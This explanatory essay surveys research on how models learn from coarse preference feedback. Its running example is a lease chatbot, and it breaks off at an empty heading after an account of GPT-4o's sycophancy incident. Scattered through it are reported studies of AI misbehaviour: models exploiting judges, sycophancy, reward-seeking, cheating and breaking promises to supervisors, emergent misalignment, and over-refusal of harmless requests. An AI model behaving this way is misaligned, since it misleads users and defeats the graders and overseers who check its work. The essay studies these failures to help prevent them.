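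*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of 40,476 preferences that has the same problem. Annotators justified each choice in a sentence or two. Reward models trained on the data beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks, but the dataset was also four times the size of its predecessor and relied partly on specialists. Annotators agreed closely on how much better one response was than the other (κ = 0.89), but the researchers calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs with large disagreements.

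### The halo effect

Separate ratings help only if people can judge the qualities separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on unrelated ones. He called this the halo effect. A bad impression of one quality can also lower the ratings of the others.

Suppose a tenant who dislikes flattery would, if calm, rate the lease answer 2 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 1 for tone and 4 for length. Irritated by the flattering opening, the tenant takes a point off each rating and gives 1, 1, 0 and 3. If a developer trains a separate reward model for correctness on such ratings, the model may learn to rate flattering answers as inaccurate. If the tenant is annoyed enough to give 0 for everything, the four ratings give the developer no more information than a single thumbs-down.

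Ratings of correctness and completeness may rise and fall together because the qualities themselves are related, not because of a halo effect. A model that invents a clause because it never consulted the lease will probably miss the fee as well. Researchers can test for a halo effect by changing one quality and checking whether ratings of another change, as Hosking and colleagues did with assertiveness and factual errors. When a response's tone affects most raters' judgements of correctness, collecting more ratings won't remove this bias.

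### Asking about the wrong qualities

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that more detailed feedback can make a reward model worse. They used about 5,000 computer-generated images, each rated by nine people for how well it suited its prompt and purpose. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, then combined them with weights.

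The direct model predicted people's ratings better from the same number of images. Its advantage was even larger for a fixed budget, assuming that each attribute costs as much to collect as an overall rating. The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers used the reward models to choose among newly generated images. People preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of comparisons and the other model's in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. They were often even less sure about single attributes. When asked which image was funnier, they answered "unsure" 98.6% of the time.

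One possible explanation is that AI models had supplied the attribute scores, and people might have scored the images differently. Another is that the 12 attributes left out something people cared about. To test the second idea, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with their own rule, under which an image was good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes now beat one that learned only the final verdict. Adding other attributes made little difference, but a model that had only the other attributes did far worse.

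A rating form works when its designer already knows what people mind. A form that asked about correctness, completeness and length would have no place for the tenant's dislike of praise, which would then distort the other ratings or go unrecorded. Adding a question for every possible complaint would take raters a lot of time. In the image comparisons, an overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while the eight questions about image quality took 186 seconds in total.

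### Asking which features mattered

A developer can also let people name the features that influenced them, and draw inferences from the features they don't mention. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* using imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour, weight and smell. If someone prefers one mushroom and mentions only its colour, the method assumes that the other five features didn't matter. It then swaps those five between the two mushrooms in every possible combination and keeps the original preference, which turns one comparison into as many as 32.

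For the lease answer, this method would separate the effects of faults that always occur together. Suppose a clean response beats one with flattery and an invented clause, and the tenant says the clause was the reason. The method adds a second comparison, in which a flattering response with a real citation beats a plain one with an invented clause. If flattery lowers the score by *a* points and an invented clause lowers it by *b*, the original comparison depends on *a* + *b* and the new one on *b* − *a*. Since the method labels both comparisons the same way, training pushes *a* towards zero.

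That is correct if the tenant doesn't mind flattery. If the tenant did mind it but thought only the clause was worth mentioning, the method produces false evidence that the flattery was acceptable. This could happen often, because users leave many of their reactions unsaid. Peng and colleagues also note that swapping features may be difficult in text. Moving a smell from one mushroom to another is simple, but transferring a tone between two lease answers means rewriting both.

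In simulations, the method learned accurate scores from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better when given real people's written descriptions of their flight preferences. The researchers then tested 36 people in three groups of 12. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the last did both and described which features were important. Feature-by-feature comparison took longer than choosing alone. The group that also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer, but the groups were so small that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

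The responses from the last group produced the best reward models. But the researchers had given participants scoring rules and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can report a rule they are consciously following, which is easier than explaining why an answer annoyed them.

### Training a judge on written reasons

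Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written reasons could reduce the amount of expert time that training needs. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. An expert can't read every output during training, so a copy of the model being trained acted as the judge. This works until the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge's scores then keep rising while the expert's fall.

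At intervals, the expert assessed a fresh batch of outputs, writing its reasoning and then giving a score. The researchers used these assessments to update the judge in two ways. The in-context methods put the feedback in the judge's prompt without changing its parameters, either as sample assessments or as a rubric based on ten outputs. The fine-tuning methods trained the judge to reproduce the expert's assessments, using between 3,000 and 20,000 at the start and half as many in each later round.

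The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. Ye and Benton defined 100% as the result of training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments.

| How the judge learned | Qwen3-8B (stories) | Haiku 4.5 (research plans) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
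| Fine-tuning on written assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

Rubrics helped Qwen3-8B considerably, with about a fiftieth as many expert assessments as direct training. For Haiku 4.5, the rubrics did no better than the grading instructions alone. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit scoring guidance. Fine-tuning still closed the whole gap for Haiku 4.5 with a tenth of the assessments.

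A further experiment with Qwen3-8B compared the reasons with the scores. A judge that learned only from the expert's written comments did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores. A judge that learned only from scores did much worse, even though it had several times as many assessments, and the model in training began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. This is good evidence that reasons carry information that a verdict lacks. However, the score-only judge produced a number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first, which may have made them harder to exploit.

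The reasons improved only the judge. The model that wrote the stories still received one score for each whole story, so if the expert had complained about a predictable ending, training would have penalized the opening too. Over many stories, a better judge can correct for this by giving higher scores to stories that have good openings and better endings.

The biggest limitation is that two versions of Claude Opus stood in for the human expert. They wrote the assessments, and their scores also measured success. Those scores were somewhat noisy, varying by four or five points out of 100 when one of the models graded the same story repeatedly. The models also wrote long explanations on request before giving a score, whereas a tenant usually decides first and explains afterwards, if at all. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method.

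### Guessing the reasons from the choices

Most existing datasets contain choices without reasons, so some researchers try to recover the reasons afterwards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance which attributes to look for. A program converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model uses examples to give each feature a name, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

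Across seven datasets, these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. On LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, even though the requests were often for harmful content.

A feature can also predict choices without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. The annotators were probably objecting to the irrelevance, so training a model to avoid the topic would be a mistake.

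Some annotators in that dataset had explained their choices in writing, which allowed a more direct check. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features that applied to each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those that didn't apply. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that recovered features resemble people's own reasons. However, the features that apply to a pair depend only on the two texts, so an annotator who chose on a whim and then looked for a difference to mention would match them too. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features caused the choices, and add that models can learn from features that didn't cause them.

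The method would probably miss the tenant's most likely complaint, which is the wrong clause number. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent a text are unlikely to reflect whether it is true. Those numbers would be almost the same for "Clause 14.3" and the correct clause, but the opening praise would change them noticeably.

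A reason that holds for a group may also be wrong for one of its members. Community Alignment's annotators as a group strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their other choices. A developer who has only one click from each tenant can't make that adjustment.

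*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of 19 attributes, including humour, politeness and respect for tradition, to predict which of two Reddit comments received more votes. A large language model rewrote comments at five levels of each attribute, and small models learned to recognize the levels. Another model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in each community. It predicted correctly 84.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.7% without the attributes, so most of its accuracy did not come from them.

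To check the model's weights, the researchers compared comment length with votes in two forums. Length correlated weakly with votes (0.12) in a history forum, where the model gave length a high weight. The correlation was −0.06 in a forum for animated images, where the model gave length little weight. For three other attributes, four annotators rated pairs of comments from the history forum, and the researchers compared these ratings with votes. The results fit the model's weights, but the annotators judged what the comments were like, and nobody asked the voters why they had voted as they did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people haven't directly validated the attributes the model learned.

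*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) turns choices between responses into written rules, adapting a method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025). A language model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes principles that would explain them. A program groups similar principles, tests them on other pairs and keeps the best, and another language model combines these into instructions of 150 to 300 words. To test whether the principles capture the preferences, a judge model counts how many principles each response in a new pair satisfies and predicts that the response satisfying more was chosen.

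| Dataset | Correct predictions with the principles | Same judge without them |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with planted bugs | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Therapy responses | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Truthfulness about common misconceptions | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Technical questions and answers | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| Secure and insecure programs | 66.7% | 45.0% |

The principles helped most with secure code and made predictions worse on two datasets. Even the high scores are weak evidence about raters' reasons, because a judge can detect a planted bug without any information about what raters thought, and it predicted the choices between therapy responses almost as well without the principles.

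On all seven datasets, a model that followed the instructions beat one trained with DPO on 1,000 pairs, with another language model as the judge. The narrowest win, with 58% of comparisons, came on a dataset of general requests and could be due to chance. On that dataset, the model that followed the instructions won only 55% of comparisons against the original model, while the model trained with DPO won 70%. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that a few rules can't sum up preferences about so many different tasks. A rule that explains why people reject legal answers, for example, may be useless for recipes.

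The difficulty with all three methods is that nobody knows the true reasons behind the choices. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) addresses this by first testing a reward model made of specialized parts on data whose hidden structure the researchers knew. When they then applied the model to real preferences, they could check only whether the parts made sense and had distinct strengths.

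Peng and colleagues' mushroom experiment suggests a test that falls between these two. Researchers could give people a rule for judging responses, collect only their choices, and see whether a method recovers the rule. This would show whether the method can find a reason people used. Confirming one tenant's objection would still require repairing the answer and asking again.

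## Experiments on what models generalize from ambiguous feedback

Developers can test what a model learned from rejections even if they never learn why users rejected its answers. They train the model on data where two explanations both fit every verdict, then test it on cases where the explanations predict different verdicts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have noticed this during training because both behaviors earned the same reward.

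To apply the design to the lease answer, suppose every rejected response flatters the tenant, cites an invented clause and gives advice about the lease. Every chosen response does none of these things and suggests asking a lawyer. Two test comparisons would then show what the model had learned:

| What the model learned to avoid | Flattery with a real clause, or plain text with an invented one? | Plain text with a real clause, or a referral to a lawyer? |
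|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Flattery with a real clause | No preference |
| Flattery | Plain text with an invented clause | No preference |
| Lease advice | No preference | Referral to a lawyer |

A real model would probably learn some mixture of the three, so experimenters look at how often it makes each choice.

### Robots that passed the first test

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated 52,326 preferences from a known scoring rule, trained a reward model on them, and trained a simulated robot to maximize the learned reward. For comparison, they trained another robot on the scoring rule itself.

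| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front. Moving closer to the mouth and moving further towards the back of the head therefore looked the same, and the reward model learned to reward the second. The robot pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The reward model gave this behaviour an average score of 277, compared with 124 for feeding the patient properly.

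The new comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so they didn't expose the error. It appeared during reinforcement learning, when the search for high-scoring behavior led the robot into situations that the comparisons had never covered. A reward model for lease answers could likewise predict 97% of tenants' verdicts and still fail once a chatbot is trained to score well on it.

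Irrelevant inputs to the reward model made the problem worse. The true score for reaching depended on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant measurements, the robot performed drastically better, though the reward model's predictions became only slightly more accurate. Irrelevant features are harder to remove from text.

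### Why more of the same data may not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed the same problem for DPO. They divided the features of a response into those that determine its quality and those that only correlate with it, and calculated how much weight training gives to each.

Take one feature of each kind: whether the citation looks genuine, and whether the answer leaves out flattery. In each comparison, a feature counts +1 if the chosen answer is the better one in that respect and −1 if it is the worse one. Let μ_c and μ_s be the averages for citations and for plainness, and let ρ be the average of their product. As long as the scores stay small, the weight on plainness is proportional to

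$$\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose that in 100 comparisons the chosen answer is better in both respects 65 times, better only in its citation 15 times, better only in its plainness 10 times, and worse in both 10 times. Then μ_c is 0.6, μ_s is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. If plainness were correlated with the verdict only because plainer answers tend to have better citations, that correlation would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It is actually 0.5, so training gives plainness a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the citation.

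The tenants may dislike flattery, or they may care only about citations. The second case could produce the same numbers if the model couldn't always recognize a fake citation, because flattery would then help it guess. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change the weight on flattery. That weight would disappear only if flattery didn't help the model predict the verdict beyond what it could already tell from the citation.

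Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the unwanted feature. For each tie, a coin flip decides which response to label "chosen". If the model scores one of them *m* points higher, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is lowest when *m* is zero, so ties train the model to score both responses equally. In the lease example, a tie would pair two responses with the same citation, one with the praise and one without. Adding one tie for every comparison would reduce the weight on plainness from 0.27 to 0.11 and raise the weight on the citation from 0.47 to 0.54.

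The researchers tested this on a language model by having it choose between descriptions of hotels. The better hotels usually had newer buildings and larger lobbies, though neither feature affected a hotel's value. A model trained with ordinary DPO chose correctly 92% of the time when the hotels followed this pattern, but only 64% when the better hotels had older buildings and smaller lobbies. A model also trained on ties scored 92% and 87%.

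### Blue diamonds in safe answers

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with real text. From PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged the safety of responses, they sampled 7,000 pairs with exactly one safe response. They used 5,000 as training comparisons, always labelling the safe response "chosen". They used the other 2,000 for measurements or left them unused.

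They then inserted zero to eight small blue diamonds into each response, so that the two responses in a pair never had the same number. The safe response received more diamonds in 95% of pairs, and a coin flip decided which response received more in the rest. A model could therefore do well by recognizing safe responses or by counting diamonds.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and tested it on 1,023 new pairs. It ranked 96.1% of them correctly when the diamonds followed the same pattern as in training, but only 71.1% when the diamonds were random. They also built 2,000 ties, each pairing a safe response from the training data with a copy that had no diamonds. They added different numbers of these ties and retrained the model from scratch.

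| Ties added | Correct with random diamonds | Sensitivity to diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| 500, picked at random | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| 500, picked by score difference | 81.3% | 2.1 |
| All 2,000 | 84.0% | 0.7 |

Sensitivity is the average squared difference between the model's scores for the same answer with and without diamonds. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that unsafe answers usually had more diamonds, the three models trained with ties scored 59.3%, 68.4% and 75.5%.

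Picking ties by score difference works because a tie corrects nothing if the model already scores its two responses equally. The size of the correction is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the score difference, so it is zero when *m* is zero and levels off when *m* is large. The researchers therefore scored every tie with the model trained without ties and kept those with the largest differences. On the reversed test, 500 ties picked this way did better than 750 picked at random. Estimating each tie's effect from gradients takes more compute and did no better on this task.

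The ties lowered accuracy on pairs with the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the diamonds did predict the right answer there. On a version of the hotel task, the ties did not lower this accuracy, and when all of them were included, accuracy on reversed hotels rose from 30.5% to 95.3%.

When the researchers kept training the existing model instead of starting again, it ranked more answers correctly but reacted to diamonds at least as strongly as before. Its accuracy with random diamonds rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, and its sensitivity to diamonds rose from 20.7 to 24.7. To check whether a chatbot has stopped reacting to flattery, a developer should therefore compare its scores for the same answer with and without the praise, and not rely on accuracy alone.

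The method also needs someone to name the unwanted feature and judge that it makes no difference. That is easy for diamonds, but if tenants dislike flattery, ties between flattering and plain answers would train the model to ignore a real complaint. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier paper, a reader raised the case of a developer whose most careful judgement is still imperfect. The reply was that ties can't improve a model beyond that judgement, though they can reduce its reliance on features that only a hasty judge would reward.

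### Reward models' taste for jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied features that nobody had planted. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of responses, with three judgements per pair. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on a popular collection of preference data.

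The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. On average, adding one of these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

A sample of the training data showed a possible cause. When only one response in a pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models strongly favored jargon. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models favored lists roughly as much as people did. The size of the imbalance in the data therefore didn't predict how far a reward model would depart from human judgement.

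Surprisingly, the reward models favored flattery slightly less than people did. The exaggerated preference appeared in general-purpose language models used as judges, which chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also cautions against assuming that human choices teach flattery. In three large datasets, the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating than the others, and the biggest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Agreement and correctness are confounded in such data.

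Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding pairs in which the rejected response had extra jargon, flattery and so on. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the correction weakened a preference that was already too weak. A developer who blames the wrong feature can therefore make a model worse, even with perfectly controlled pairs.

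### Avoiding the whole subject

The tenant's chatbot might also learn to stop giving lease advice. The corresponding failure in safety training is over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. The harmful answers that developers reject tend to follow requests with alarming words, so a model can learn to refuse requests that contain those words. It might then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

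Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) produced a simple version of this failure in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Their models answered questions about a document, and in some of the training data the chosen answer was always "no answer". When the share of such data rose from 10% to 90%, the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell sharply.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a more realistic measurement. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and attention to risk. Its refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on a set of alignment tests, many of which include requests that a model should refuse. The largest increase, from 7% to 40%, was on a test of how models respond to users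 who depend on them emotionally.

These figures show that training for good behaviour can make a model more reluctant in ordinary use, but not what caused the refusals. To test whether the model reacted to alarming words, experimenters would have to vary the words and the danger of the request separately, as Moya and colleagues did with diamonds and safety.

### Good behaviour that spreads

The same study is also the best evidence that feedback can generalize broadly in the intended direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits in 12 fields, including law, health and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model. Another model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

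The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had designed for other purposes, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a statistically significant amount on three. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one of these, which used programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

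More refusals can't explain most of these gains. In 20 tests, the researchers looked only at cases where neither model had refused, and the model with the extra data still did better in 19.

Each conversation came with its own written grading criteria, so this is weaker evidence than it first seems against the worry that whole-response feedback teaches the wrong lesson. In one example, a user asks whether a medical trial that the chatbot cited earlier was real. The criteria require the chatbot to retract the claim clearly, avoid invented citations, separate the evidence for two different bowel diseases and offer only claims that the user can check. A grader who applies this list knows much more about what is wrong with a response than a developer who sees only the tenant's thumbs-down.

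The paper doesn't explain how the criteria combine into a reward. The criteria specified in advance which standard mattered, but not where in the response the fault was. If each response received a single score, as is usual, training still had to determine which passage had raised or lowered it. A highlight without a stated reason, by contrast, shows where the fault is but not which standard applies.

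In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the specific criteria improved on seven. This shows that training on the same questions can generalize very differently when the reward criteria change. It doesn't show that specificity alone made the difference, because the two rewards also differed in what they valued.

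### Bad behaviour that spreads, and how context limits it

As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One proposed explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters, and training it on harmful answers makes it more likely to imitate a harmful one in general.

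Jagadeesh and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained a model to give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on general questions about its values and intentions fell by 0.46, more than the 0.35 drop on a medical test. When they used a model that had already been trained on beneficial traits, the general score fell by only 0.07, although the medical score still fell by 0.31. The first model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the second model's resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from these traits.

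Wichers and colleagues introduced inoculation prompting in 2025. Developers train a model on responses that contain bad behaviour, but add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that behaviour. The model is then less likely to misbehave when the instruction is absent. In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar change reduced the emergent misalignment that came from rewarding a model for cheating.

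Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset for the lease chatbot all flatter the tenant. The developer could add "Begin by praising the tenant" to each training prompt and leave it out when real tenants use the chatbot. Because the instruction already accounts for the praise, the chatbot is less likely to learn to praise tenants without it.

A flattering answer suggests that the chatbot should flatter everyone, but not if something else explains the flattery, such as an instruction to flatter. Adding that instruction resembles changing an auxiliary hypothesis, as Poincaré did when he kept Neumann's theory by replacing Wiener's assumption about brightness.

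The parallel has limits. Poincaré changed only how physicists interpreted a result, whereas a developer who adds an instruction changes the training data, which includes the prompt. Poincaré's replacement also logically removed the contradiction, while an added instruction only makes a bad habit less likely, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally. Finally, the developer must already know about the flattery to mention it in the prompt, so the method can't diagnose an unexplained thumbs-down.

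### Separating several explanations of one change

The model might also learn to do whatever it predicts the grader (the person or program that scores its responses) will reward. The two tests at the start of the section would miss this. Such a chatbot would stop inventing clauses for tenants who seemed likely to check them but keep inventing them for everyone else.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, developed a way to measure this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. They trained a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward a particular programming style, such as using list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop). If the model then uses more list comprehensions, the cause may be reward-seeking. But the model may instead have inferred that users also want them, or the training text may have made the style more salient.

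To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of the model on opposite sets of articles. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions and the user prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use list comprehensions. These invented figures show how it works:

| What drives the model | Grader wants comprehensions, user wants loops | Grader wants loops, user wants comprehensions | Difference |
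|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The user's preference | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Familiarity with the style | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The difference in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. Differences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small.

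The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether the articles described graders who reward honesty or finishing the task. The articles affected the early version much less.

The researchers also checked the test on models whose tendencies they knew. The difference was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward, compared with 33 for the original. On short programming tasks, the test also identified the right authority in three models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. These checks make the test credible, but it measures how a model responds to beliefs that experimenters have planted, and a deployed chatbot may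 not have such beliefs about its tenants.

### What predicts the direction

A feature's frequency in the training data clearly affects how much a model relies on it. Adding ties, for example, makes an unwanted feature a worse predictor and reduces the model's reliance on it. But frequency is a poor guide by itself. The reward models' preference for jargon arose from an imbalance of only 54 to 46. Shuieh and colleagues trained 162 models with misleading features in 10% or 90% of the data, and the larger share sometimes lowered accuracy, sometimes made little difference and occasionally helped. The training method also mattered. In mathematics, DPO and KTO did better than imitation of correct answers, but they did worse in most of the tasks with documents.

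Ease of learning probably explains part of the rest, since a small model can count diamonds more easily than it can judge whether an answer is dangerous. None of these experiments made the same feature easier or harder to detect while holding its frequency constant, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A larger model also doesn't necessarily avoid the easy feature. On the reversed hotels, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 12.7% without ties, worse than the 30.5% of the model with 1 billion, although the larger model's figure comes from a single run.

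The evidence for prior habits and context is better controlled, because experimenters kept the examples the same. Training on the same bad medical advice damaged one starting model's general behaviour far more than another's. Training on the same conversations led to broad improvement under one standard of judgement and to none under another. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how habits could have this effect. It treats a reward model as a network of responses, linked partly by human comparisons and partly by similarities the model learned from its earlier training on text. A verdict on one response spreads along both kinds of link, so it also affects responses the model already treats as similar.

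These findings suggest that if a chatbot flatters tenants whenever it invents a lease clause, rejecting those responses should quickly reduce the flattery. Praise in the first sentence is easy to detect, while an invented clause looks just like a real one to a model that hasn't checked the lease. If the model also learns to avoid invented clauses, it should mostly stop citing clauses, because answers without citations were already more common than correct ones. A developer can test the prediction about flattery by having the model choose between a flattering answer with a real clause and a plain answer with an invented one.

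## What happened when products learned from coarse feedback

In those experiments, researchers could test for flattery or blue diamonds because they had decided beforehand what to look for. Developers of commercial models often notice a bad habit first and search for its cause afterwards. OpenAI, Google and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have published accounts of such searches. Users' verdicts played a part in only some of them:

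| Model | What produced the score | Did a user judge the response? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, plus other rewards | Yes, for part of the score |
| Tab (Cursor) | Whether a programmer accepted a suggestion | Yes |
| Composer (Cursor) | Programmers' reactions to the agent's work | Indirectly, because a program interpreted what they did |
| ChatGPT with the "Nerdy" personality (OpenAI) | A reward for playful style | No |
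| A small experimental model (Google) | A penalty for taking shortcuts | No |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and then restored the previous version of the model.

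OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the longer account, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but it also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check.

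Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a plain answer about a lease one point above a flattering one, while a score based on users' clicks puts the flattering one two points ahead. If the click score makes up 20% of the total, the plain answer wins by 0.4 points. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although neither the users nor the main reward has changed.

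Users may have pressed thumbs-up because they enjoyed the agreement. In that case, training credited the right feature, and the mistake was to treat enjoyment as the standard. Alternatively, users may have approved of useful answers that happened to agree with them, and training wrongly credited the agreement. A count of clicks can't distinguish these two cases, and they need different fixes, since asking users to highlight what they liked would help only in the second.

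OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users received it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win clicks by flattery would do well in both training and the A/B test. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since added one and decided that personality problems can block a release.

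OpenAI's diagnosis has the problem Duhem described. Rolling back the update removed every change at once, so the improvement shows only that something in the update was at fault. To divide the blame among the three changes it names, OpenAI would need to train eight versions, one for each combination of changes, and measure sycophancy in all of them. The versions with exactly two changes would matter most if a combination was at fault. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either account, and in the longer one it calls its explanation an early assessment.

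A small experiment shows why the clicks aren't the only possible cause. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. An automatic check rewarded correct answers, and no person judged them. Most versions of the model also saw an answer suggested by someone else, and the researchers varied how often that suggestion was right.

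When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The reward was the same throughout, so the accuracy of the suggestions must explain the difference. Copying suggestions that were usually right was a sound strategy for a weak model, and it differs from flattery. But if GPT-4o's users were often right in its training data, rewards for correct answers could also have taught it to agree.

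### Rejected suggestions and unwritten code

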